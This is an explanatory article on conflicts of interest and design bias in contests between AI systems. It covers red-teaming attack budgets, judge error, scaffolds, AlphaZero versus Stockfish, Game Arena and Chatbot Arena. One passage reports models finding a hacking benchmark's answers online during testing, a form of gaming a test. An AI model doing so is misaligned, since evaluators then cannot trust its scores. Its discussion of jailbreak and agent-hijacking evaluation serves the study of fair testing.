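# Conflicts of interest in contests between rival AI systems, and how test design can favour one side

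## How a contest between AI systems is set up, and who has a stake in it

A bake-off is a contest that puts rival systems through the same tasks or attacks to rank them. In artificial intelligence, the contestants are mostly large language models and the agents that companies build on them. A bake-off can be a benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule), a game match, a public vote between two answers, or a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. A conflict of interest exists when someone who designs, runs, pays for, judges or publishes the contest has a stake in its outcome. This happens often in AI, partly because the organisations that know enough to run a hard test tend to sell one of the systems in it, or protection against the failures it reveals.

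Buyers rely on contest scores because AI capability is what Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, treat as a "credence good", a product whose quality the customer cannot directly assess. Investors put money into high scorers, which makes winning the next contest more valuable. Regulators cannot observe a developer's capabilities directly either, so they act on public scores, audits and incident reports. Safety researchers use attack results to find weaknesses and to tell whether a defence works. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, note that journalists treat leaderboard positions as evidence of how far AI has come and report them to readers who never see the test conditions.

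### The parties and what they stand to gain

| Role | What this party controls | What it may gain if one side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The tasks and the scoring rule | Sales, if it also builds a contestant; citations and attention, if the result is striking |
| Funder | Whether the contest happens, and sometimes early sight of the questions | A return on a shareholding, or a market for its own product |
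| Host | The servers, the software and the rules of entry | Traffic and fees; more if it owns part of a contestant |
| Contestant | Which version of its system to enter | Customers, capital and recruits |
| Attacker | How hard to try, and against whom | Prize money, reputation, or customers for a security product when the target fails |
| Judge | What counts as a success | Often nothing directly, though an employer or client may gain |
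| Publisher | Which results appear, and under what headline | Readers, or publicity for a favoured side |

One organisation can fill most of these roles at once. Everyone who wrote *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial systems, works for Iterate.ai, which sells enterprise AI. The firm built the test, paid the $245.99 it cost to run, kept the questions private and published the scores. *IBIB* is unusually frank in disclosing all of this and conceding that an outside reader cannot check a private question set.

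Dave and colleagues point out that even formally separate evaluators may take fees from the developers they grade, or sell them other services. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same worry about private leaderboards, such as those run by the data company Scale AI, and suggests that their owners publish a statement of financial ties. Some stakes are not financial. A government may want a foreign rival's model to look dangerous, and an AI safety campaigner may find a failed test more useful than a passed one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which can at least be addressed through disclosure and recusal.

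### The choices every contest has to make

The organiser starts by picking tasks. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) imagine two models that each solve half of all the tasks in a field. If the organiser keeps only the tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. They see a milder version in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer.

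The result can also depend on which version of each system is tested. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran the same openly downloadable models through several companies' servers and got significantly different scores, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A red-team organiser must choose whether to test the bare model or the product with its system-level safeguards, which are the filters and classifiers that a developer runs around the model.

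The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and budget during a test, can determine which model wins. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a comparison on programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5% when both ran in the same plain command-line scaffold. On the figures reported by their makers, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds on a similar benchmark changed scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Smaller settings, such as internet access, also matter. On a hacking benchmark with internet access switched on, NIST, the US standards agency, caught GPT-5 finding the answer online in three instances and OpenAI's o3 in one, and found no such case for any other model.

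The usual score in a red-teaming contest is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the system does what the attacker wanted. It depends heavily on the attack budget, meaning the number of attempts, the time and the computing power the attacker may use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a study that reported 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established rival. The study drew 392 responses per request for its own method and scored the best one, but drew a single response for the rival.

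An organiser also decides whether to use fixed attacks, which testers prepare in advance and reuse unchanged, or adaptive attacks, which they revise against the system under test. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest ready-made attack against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that red-teamers developed for that model worked 81% of the time. If one contestant faces fixed attacks and another faces adaptive ones, the ranking mostly reflects which system the attackers worked harder on.

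An AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, increasingly decides whether an attack worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks in two ways. The success rate was 96.0% under a crude check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under an AI judge that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. They also read the 50 final answers from one of the three models themselves and found that 31 merely translated the request.

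A contestant may control what is published about its results. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, described its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as independent, but noted in the same post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Even when all results are public, someone chooses which to emphasise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports that score for a setup with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% for the minimal setup that ARC Prize offers to all providers.

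### Attack budgets in numbers

Suppose that every attempt on a system succeeds with the same probability $p$, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 2%, the chance that at least one attempt works is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten, 40% for 25 and about 87% for 100. So if a tester attacks one system once per scenario and an equally robust rival 100 times, and counts a scenario as lost when any attempt works, the published rates will be about 2% and 87%. The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. If the more robust system has $p$ = 1% and faces 100 attempts per scenario, while the weaker one has $p$ = 5% and faces five, the more robust system would lose about 63% of scenarios and the weaker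 one about 23%.

Both assumptions, independence and a constant $p$, usually fail in practice. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises $p$, so the chance of at least one success rises faster than the formula predicts. It rises more slowly when attempts are nearly identical, because they tend to succeed or fail together, and when some scenarios are harder than others. NIST repeated each of five hijacking attacks 25 times and saw the average success rate go from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 tries would have been almost certain. Some of the tasks were evidently much harder to force than others, and repetition did little for the harder ones.

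Equal budgets are therefore necessary, but they don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of giving way on each attempt at any request, while another always gives way on 2% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, both have an expected success rate of 2%. After 100 attempts per request, the first has given way on 87% of requests and the second still on only 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they drew 49 responses per request from Meta's Llama 2 under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% in all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Which of two such systems is "safer" depends on how many tries a real attacker gets. *EvalSafetyGap*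 (2026) recommends that testers choose a series of budgets before the evaluation and report results for all of them, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

A judge's errors can give two equally robust systems different scores, even when the budgets match. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate of attacks, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected score is $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but one system scores 46% and the other 60%. These scores result if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. They also cite a real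 case in which earlier researchers noticed that their judges often marked a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

### Rigging, familiarity and framing

There are at least three possible explanations when a contest favours the party that ran it, and each needs different evidence, but critics tend to give only one.

Rigging is deliberate, and intent is very hard to establish from scores alone, without an admission or a leaked document. Branford and Kraft say that widespread misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. They recount an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

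Familiarity can bias a contest without any bad intent. People know their own system's quirks and look for a bug when it does badly, but they tend to accept a rival's bad result as a finding. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) examined this kind of bias in software that cleans up data from a particular DNA chip. In the papers that introduced them, new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. When later authors with no stake in either method compared the same pairs, the new methods won 64.3% of the time. The drop probably reflects both familiarity and selective reporting, which the survey could not separate. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found a close parallel in AI research when it retested 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights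 during training. Much of the speed-up that earlier papers had claimed over the standard method came from poor tuning. Under fair tuning, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as the standard method on the largest models in the study.

OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its safety tests of Anthropic's models could not be a strict comparison, citing "deep familiarity with our own models" as one reason. In one test, it replayed attacks that red-teamers had found against OpenAI's own systems. The usual advice, given in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, is that the tester should either be about equally familiar with every entrant or involve each entrant's makers so that all entrants compete under their best conditions. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* adds that equal familiarity is very difficult to achieve.

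A tester with no entrant of its own can also design a test that puts one side at a disadvantage. ARC Prize used a generic scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 so that no provider would have an edge. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, although OpenAI trains and sells the model with both kinds of memory. Restoring both raised its score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%.

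The later reporting of that number is a problem of framing, in which the headline claims more than the test supports, though the test itself may be sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the first score came from the public tasks and the second from the official leaderboard. With the original scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks and only 7.8% on the official leaderboard, so the two sets of tasks were not interchangeable and the comparison could not show which model was better. Readers can often catch this kind of error by checking the test conditions, but doing so does not help against rigging.

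When a party with a stake in the outcome wins, any of the three explanations may apply, or the win may be honest. In the genetics survey, the interested authors exaggerated, but their methods still won most of the neutral comparisons, so reversing their verdicts would have been wrong more often than right. Interested parties also publish results that are unfavourable to them. OpenAI reported that Claude models slightly outperformed its own o3 at obeying system-level instructions over conflicting user requests. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro was 3.3 points lower than the one the Center for AI Safety obtained. OpenAI had an obvious motive to complain about the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, but its complaint was substantially right. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them clearly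 along with the cost. ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra both ways, found a gap of 37 points, and promised to publish both kinds of score from then on.

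## AlphaZero against Stockfish, and a chess contest hosted by a contestant's owner

ARC Prize's decision to run one model under two setups has a precedent in computer chess. A developer matched its program against a rival and, after complaints about the conditions, held another match under different ones.

In December 2017 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, a free, open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces, drew 72 and lost none.

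DeepMind built AlphaZero, chose Stockfish's version and settings, supplied the machines, played the games in private and wrote the report. It released ten of the 100 games. A chess game has an objective result, so there were no judges to influence, as there are in rankings by public vote. Any unfair advantage would have come from the match conditions.

### How the 2017 conditions could have weakened Stockfish

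The match gave each engine exactly one minute per move. Stockfish contains code that spots critical positions and spends extra time on them, and a fixed minute makes that code useless. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said the engine's strength "will suffer significantly" under such a clock, in a statement printed in full in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. DeepMind said it chose its settings to match tournament conditions. But most tournaments give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game, as the AI researcher José Camacho Collados pointed out in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017).

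Another complaint was that Stockfish had too little memory. Stockfish keeps a table of positions it has already examined so that it does not have to analyse them again, and its parallel search threads share their findings through that table. DeepMind ran 64 threads and gave the table 1 gigabyte. In Lejeune's forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, the Stockfish developer Gary Linscott calculated that at 70 million positions a second and ten bytes for each, Stockfish would write about 700 megabytes every second and overwrite the table some 40 times during a single move. He thought 32 or 64 gigabytes would have been right.

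Chess programs usually have an opening book, a stored list of good early moves, and endgame tablebases, which give perfect play once few pieces remain. The 2017 paper does not state whether Stockfish had either, and critics assumed it had neither. AlphaZero had neither, but it had learned a good deal about openings from its 44 million training games.

Stockfish ran on 64 threads of ordinary processors, and AlphaZero on four TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". There was no agreed way to compare the computing power of the two kinds of chip, and nobody could buy AlphaZero's hardware. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura wrongly complained that AlphaZero had used a supercomputer and Stockfish something like a laptop. A laptop has far fewer than 64 threads, and the 5,000 TPUs that generated AlphaZero's training games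 were not used in the match.

Finally, Stockfish 8 was a year old. An open letter from a Stockfish contributor, quoted in Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish in a Straitjacket?* (2018), put the newest version more than 40 Elo ahead of it in fast games. Elo is the rating scale used in chess. If a player takes a share $s$ of the points, counting a draw as half a point, the implied lead is

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

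AlphaZero's 64 points out of 100 correspond to a lead of 100 Elo, and a handicap of 40 Elo on Stockfish would account for a large part of it.

The critics drew different conclusions. Nelson Hernandez, who chooses openings for TCEC, compared the match to a boxing bout in which one side had picked the referee and judges and then written the story afterwards. The contributor who wrote the open letter was milder and attributed the settings to unfamiliarity with Stockfish, since nobody had contacted its team beforehand. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions but did not predict a Stockfish win, and he thought AlphaZero could also have played better if DeepMind had put in more work. Lejeune went furthest, arguing that a current Stockfish with a proper time control, memory and opening book would have been 100 Elo stronger, which would have erased AlphaZero's lead.

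H. G. Muller, another programmer in Lejeune's thread, estimated that the small table had weakened Stockfish by only 10 to 16 Elo, because overfilling a table has little effect until it reaches about tenfold. In the forum thread *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, Kai Laskos reported a higher figure from 1,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one with ample memory and one with a table about 50 times too small. The copy with ample memory won 189, lost 66 and drew the rest, a lead of 43 Elo, though Laskos expected a smaller effect in slower games.

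Laskos then used a Stockfish with four times the thinking time as a stand-in for AlphaZero. It beat a bare Stockfish by 19 wins to 1, with 20 draws, but won only three games, lost two and drew 35 against a Stockfish with an opening book, its own time management and tablebases. This looked like strong evidence for Lejeune's view. Rasmus Althoff objected that games between two versions of Stockfish show only how much extra search depth helps against Stockfish, whereas AlphaZero won by judging positions differently. Laskos also admitted that the book had been built to beat Stockfish, which probably exaggerated the difference between the two results.

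### The rerun

DeepMind played a new match in early 2018, changing most of the conditions the critics had attacked. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the results that December in the *Science* version of their paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | 2017 match | 2018 main match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clock | One minute for every move | Three hours, plus 15 seconds a move |
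| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's memory table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's endgame tablebases | Not stated | Up to six pieces |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |
| Implied lead | 100 Elo | 52 Elo |

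For the rerun, DeepMind gave Stockfish the configuration from TCEC's 2016 final, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero at DeepMind, confirmed that the time control came from the same event. Copying these settings was probably the best decision in the rerun, because an interested party has far less room to choose settings that favour it when it uses ones that a neutral body fixed two years earlier for other purposes.

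Separate matches dealt with the remaining objections. AlphaZero beat the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018, and *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) relays DeepMind's account that the results were almost the same as against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero also beat a variant with a strong opening book, although Stockfish now won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had black. In that match AlphaZero randomised some of its opening moves to avoid repeating games and lost some games as a result, so the book may not account for all of Stockfish's improvement. AlphaZero also won matches that started from twelve common human openings and from the openings of TCEC's 2016 final.

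No setting could make the hardware equal, but DeepMind tested AlphaZero's margin by cutting its thinking time while leaving Stockfish's unchanged. McGourty (2018) reports in *AlphaZero really is that good* that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero was down to a thirtieth. Cutting the time to a tenth is roughly like running AlphaZero on a machine ten times slower, so the hardware could explain the result only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage.

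### How much of the margin came from the conditions

The lead fell from 100 Elo to 52, so a reasonable rough guess is that the conditions accounted for half of the original margin. The data are not sufficient to establish the exact share.

Even if the 100 games in 2017 were independent, chance would leave AlphaZero's lead uncertain by about 33 Elo either way, and the drop between the two matches could be anywhere from about 14 to 82 Elo. The true range is probably wider, because engines repeat themselves when no openings are prescribed. In a 100-game TCEC test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into five opening categories.

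The other problem is that DeepMind changed the clock, memory, processors and tablebases at once, so nobody can say which changes mattered. Slower chess also produces more draws between strong engines, which shrinks an Elo lead even if the earlier conditions were fair. On the other hand, the 2017 paper found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which should have widened the lead. A series of matches that changed one condition at a time would have separated these effects. DeepMind had less reason to run such a series, because it claimed that AlphaZero was stronger, not that it was 100 Elo stronger.

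That claim held up. Lejeune's prediction that fair conditions would close the gap failed, and Althoff's doubts about the Stockfish-against-Stockfish experiments look justified. Romstad's prediction did well, as the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. The complaints about the first match were mostly sound, but many people wrongly concluded from them that AlphaZero's win was an artefact.

DeepMind ran the rerun and funded it together with Alphabet. Outsiders could not repeat it because DeepMind never released the program. Lai said that AlphaZero was tightly coupled to Google's internal systems, and that the published algorithms mattered more than the code. DeepMind released 210 games, all from the main match or the match with TCEC openings. It published none from the match against the opening book, which some readers of the thread most wanted to see.

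### What independent leagues do differently

TCEC and the Computer Chess Championship, run by Chess.com, let many engines compete under published conditions. Their organisers set the time limits and choose the machines for everyone. TCEC bans all updates to an engine once play has started in its knockout cup, according to Chessdom, a chess news site. Neither league can eliminate the hardware problem. Chess.com specified one machine for conventional engines (48 processor cores) and another for neural ones (four high-end graphics chips), and disclosed both specifications, according to *Live Now*.

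TCEC also doesn't let the engines choose their openings. Its final uses 50 starting positions, new each season, and both engines play each position from both sides. Many of the positions are chosen to favour one colour, because evenly matched engines starting from balanced positions would draw nearly 90% of their games and luck would decide the title. TCEC's organisers say that neural engines tend to neglect lines they rate as inferior during training, so forcing them into such lines tests a weakness that is greater in neural engines than in conventional ones. AlphaZero also had a harder time with black in the TCEC openings. Set openings can reasonably be called a fairer test of all-round chess or a handicap, depending on whether one thinks an engine should be allowed to choose its own.

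The people who run computer chess contests can also have a stake in them. Chess.com bought the chess engine Komodo in 2018, and Komodo has competed in Chess.com's championship. Jeroen Noomen, who picks the openings for the TCEC final, used to advise the makers of two chess programs, Rebel and Rybka, on their opening books, as TCEC discloses on its site. Hernandez, the harshest critic of DeepMind's match, picks the openings for TCEC's lower divisions and might have liked to see AlphaZero enter.

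AlphaZero never entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), but engines built on similar ideas did, mainly Leela Chess Zero, an open-source attempt to reproduce DeepMind's method. Another neural engine, AllieStein, reached the final of TCEC's 16th season and repeated an opening idea that AlphaZero had played against Stockfish, as *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* recounts. These results can't confirm AlphaZero's 2018 score, since the engines are different programs, but they show that the approach could compete at the top level on machines DeepMind didn't choose, which is the part of the claim that most needed outside support.

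Stockfish's developers then adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* dates the network's successful debut to the 19th season. In the 20th season's final, which ended in February 2021, Stockfish beat Leela by 14 wins to 8 with 78 draws, and it has dominated both leagues since. AlphaZero therefore beat an older kind of Stockfish that had no neural network, and nobody outside DeepMind can find out how it would do against the current one.

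### Kaggle's Game Arena

Google hosted another chess contest in August 2025, this time between language models. Its subsidiary Kaggle, a data-science competition platform that Google bought in 2017 (Virtualization Review, *Google's Kaggle Game Arena AI Models Hold Chess Tourney to Evaluate Performance*, 2025), launched Game Arena, where models play games against each other. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes the opening event as a joint project of Kaggle and Google DeepMind. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) lists eight entrants, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were Google's. OpenAI also had two, and Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had one each. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a post by a Google DeepMind product manager, nevertheless calls the platform "independent".

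Under the rules, every model received the game as text, with no tools such as a chess engine and no help checking whether a move was legal. The public event was a knockout with matches of up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. OpenAI's o3 won and xAI's Grok 4 came second, so both finished ahead of the host's models. The organisers estimated o3's strength at 1686 on the human rating scale and Grok 4's at 1395, according to Chessdom (2025).

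A four-game match is weak evidence of which of two similar models is stronger. Suppose the better one wins each game with probability 64%, AlphaZero's share of the points in 2017, and that no game ends in a draw. It wins the match 55% of the time, ties 32% and loses 14%. The organisers seem to have understood this, because they based their ranking on more than 40 matches for each pairing, most of them played off camera. That ranking deserves more weight than the knockout that the audience watched.

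Gemini's loss in Google's own tournament is some evidence that Google did not skew the rules in Gemini's favour, or at least not by enough to decide the result. Google may still have given it a smaller advantage, since Gemini might have done worse under another host. But outsiders were much better able to check the results than in 2017, because they could get access to all eight models and replay the games themselves, whereas DeepMind had never released AlphaZero.

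Google's main remaining influence over the results is its choice of games. Its launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, presents Game Arena as a continuation of DeepMind's long record with games, from Atari to Go. With that experience, Google may well know better than its rivals how to train for the next game. In February 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion in which players try to identify secret enemies among them. Both are harder to run fairly than chess. Poker involves so much luck that it takes a great many hands to show skill, and a model's result in Werewolf depends on the other players, so the host's choice of line-ups can affect the ranking.

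## Chatbot Arena: picking the best of many private entries

Google can influence Game Arena through its choice of games. Nobody has that kind of control over Chatbot Arena, where members of the public write the questions and judge the answers. Critics of Chatbot Arena complain that a few large companies could privately enter many unreleased models and then release whichever one did best.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company, and is now called Arena. According to The Decoder, AI companies often cite its ranking to show off new models.

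### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, chosen by the operator and labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before picking the better answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, so nobody can favour a model for its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

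Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every contestant a single number and treats the gap between two numbers as a prediction of who wins. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The scale matches Elo in chess, so a model with a ten-point lead wins only about 51% of the time. The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of the model's performance. That assumption fails if a company enters many models and keeps only the luckiest.

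### What the 2025 audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a handful of large companies. The paper combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's word for a single comparison), covering 243 models from 42 providers.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which builds language models and enters them on Arena, so they had a stake in the results. The team began looking into the site after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals, and learned about private testing when they asked the organisers why. They disclose all of this in the paper.

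Arena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes, so the team looked for private models by running 5,864 battles through an automated browser between January and March 2025 and asking each model to identify itself. The team voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the scores. They identified 64 private models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, plus 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and Amazon had seven. The team found none from academic laboratories.

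These counts are approximate because a model's output sometimes names the wrong developer. Meta may also stand out partly because the three months came just before its big launch. There are earlier signs of the practice too. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and a different Gemini model took it back a day later. Singh and colleagues think Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions at once.

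Private testing was public knowledge, but a small laboratory reading the rules could easily have missed that it was allowed to enter a dozen versions. In a point-by-point reply, Arena said that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing one did not. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere entered its private variants for their experiments and had never entered any before.

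Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while the startup Reka's peak was 3.3%. These peaks come from days with only 100 to 200 sampled battles. OpenAI's peak was on 28 February 2025, for a GPT-4.5 preview with the previous day's date in its name. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site better for visitors. The policy LMArena (2025) published that May gave new models a sampling weight of five until they had 3,000 votes, the top ten models a weight of three, and most others one. Some of the disparity therefore follows from a general rule, but that rule benefits companies that launch often and rank high.

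Exposure matters because it brings in data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it, whereas a developer whose model is hosted by someone else could usually request only 20% of the conversations. Entering more private variants also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

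Arena objected that the share of open models was really 40.9%, which is close to the paper's own total of 38.6% for open-weight and fully open-source models combined. Arena had read the paper's figure for fully open-source models as if it included open-weight ones.

### What Arena data is worth in training

To test whether this data gives an advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena conversations (0%, 30% or 70%). They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

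| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain that Singh and colleagues put at up to 112%, while general knowledge stayed flat or slipped a little. Arena replied that the experiment shows nothing about scores on Arena itself, because ArenaHard has no human voters. In defence, Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's.

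Arena is right that nobody should expect a 112% gain on the real leaderboard. The two measures correlate highly across ordinary models, but they may not agree about a model trained on Arena conversations, and GPT-4o may score the style of those conversations higher than people do. The data is probably still useful, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a company with many of last month's prompts has a fair idea of what next month's test will contain.

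The audit's finding about removed models is weaker evidence of favouritism. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, but also 80% of proprietary ones. The removals are a larger problem for accuracy, because a model that Arena stopped showing early keeps a score based on an older mix of questions. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

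### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the version of its Maverick model on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public inspection and added the downloadable version to the site, where, according to The Decoder, it did significantly worse.

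The battles showed the effect of the customisation. Surge AI reports that the experimental version, when asked for the time, replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never answered the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It sells human evaluation and training data, so it has a commercial reason to criticise free votes from the public. The 52% figure is also hard to take at face value, because when the only choices are A and B, a coin toss would disagree half the time. But anyone could read the emoji-laden answers, so Surge AI had no need to exaggerate them.

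LeCun's later remark that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks fits this episode. The problem here differed from lucky selection, though people often confuse the two. More votes would have measured the experimental model more precisely, but the ranking would still have misled anyone who downloaded Maverick. Arena needed a rule that the model on the leaderboard must be the one the public can use.

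### How much luck there is in the best of 27

Suppose a company enters $N$ variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error $\sigma$. The highest score will then overstate the truth by $c_N\sigma$ on average, where

$$c_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

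and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The value of $c_N$ is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. So the best of 27 identical entries looks about two standard errors better than it is.

Singh and colleagues calculate that after $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a model's score is about $347.4/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and had each received 3,000 votes, the top variant's score would have been about 13 points too high. No user would notice a gap that size, which is the difference between winning 50% and 52% of battles, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

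The team tested this with real voters by entering the same small vision model twice under different names, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals of the two scores, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the best of several entries takes advantage of such chance differences.

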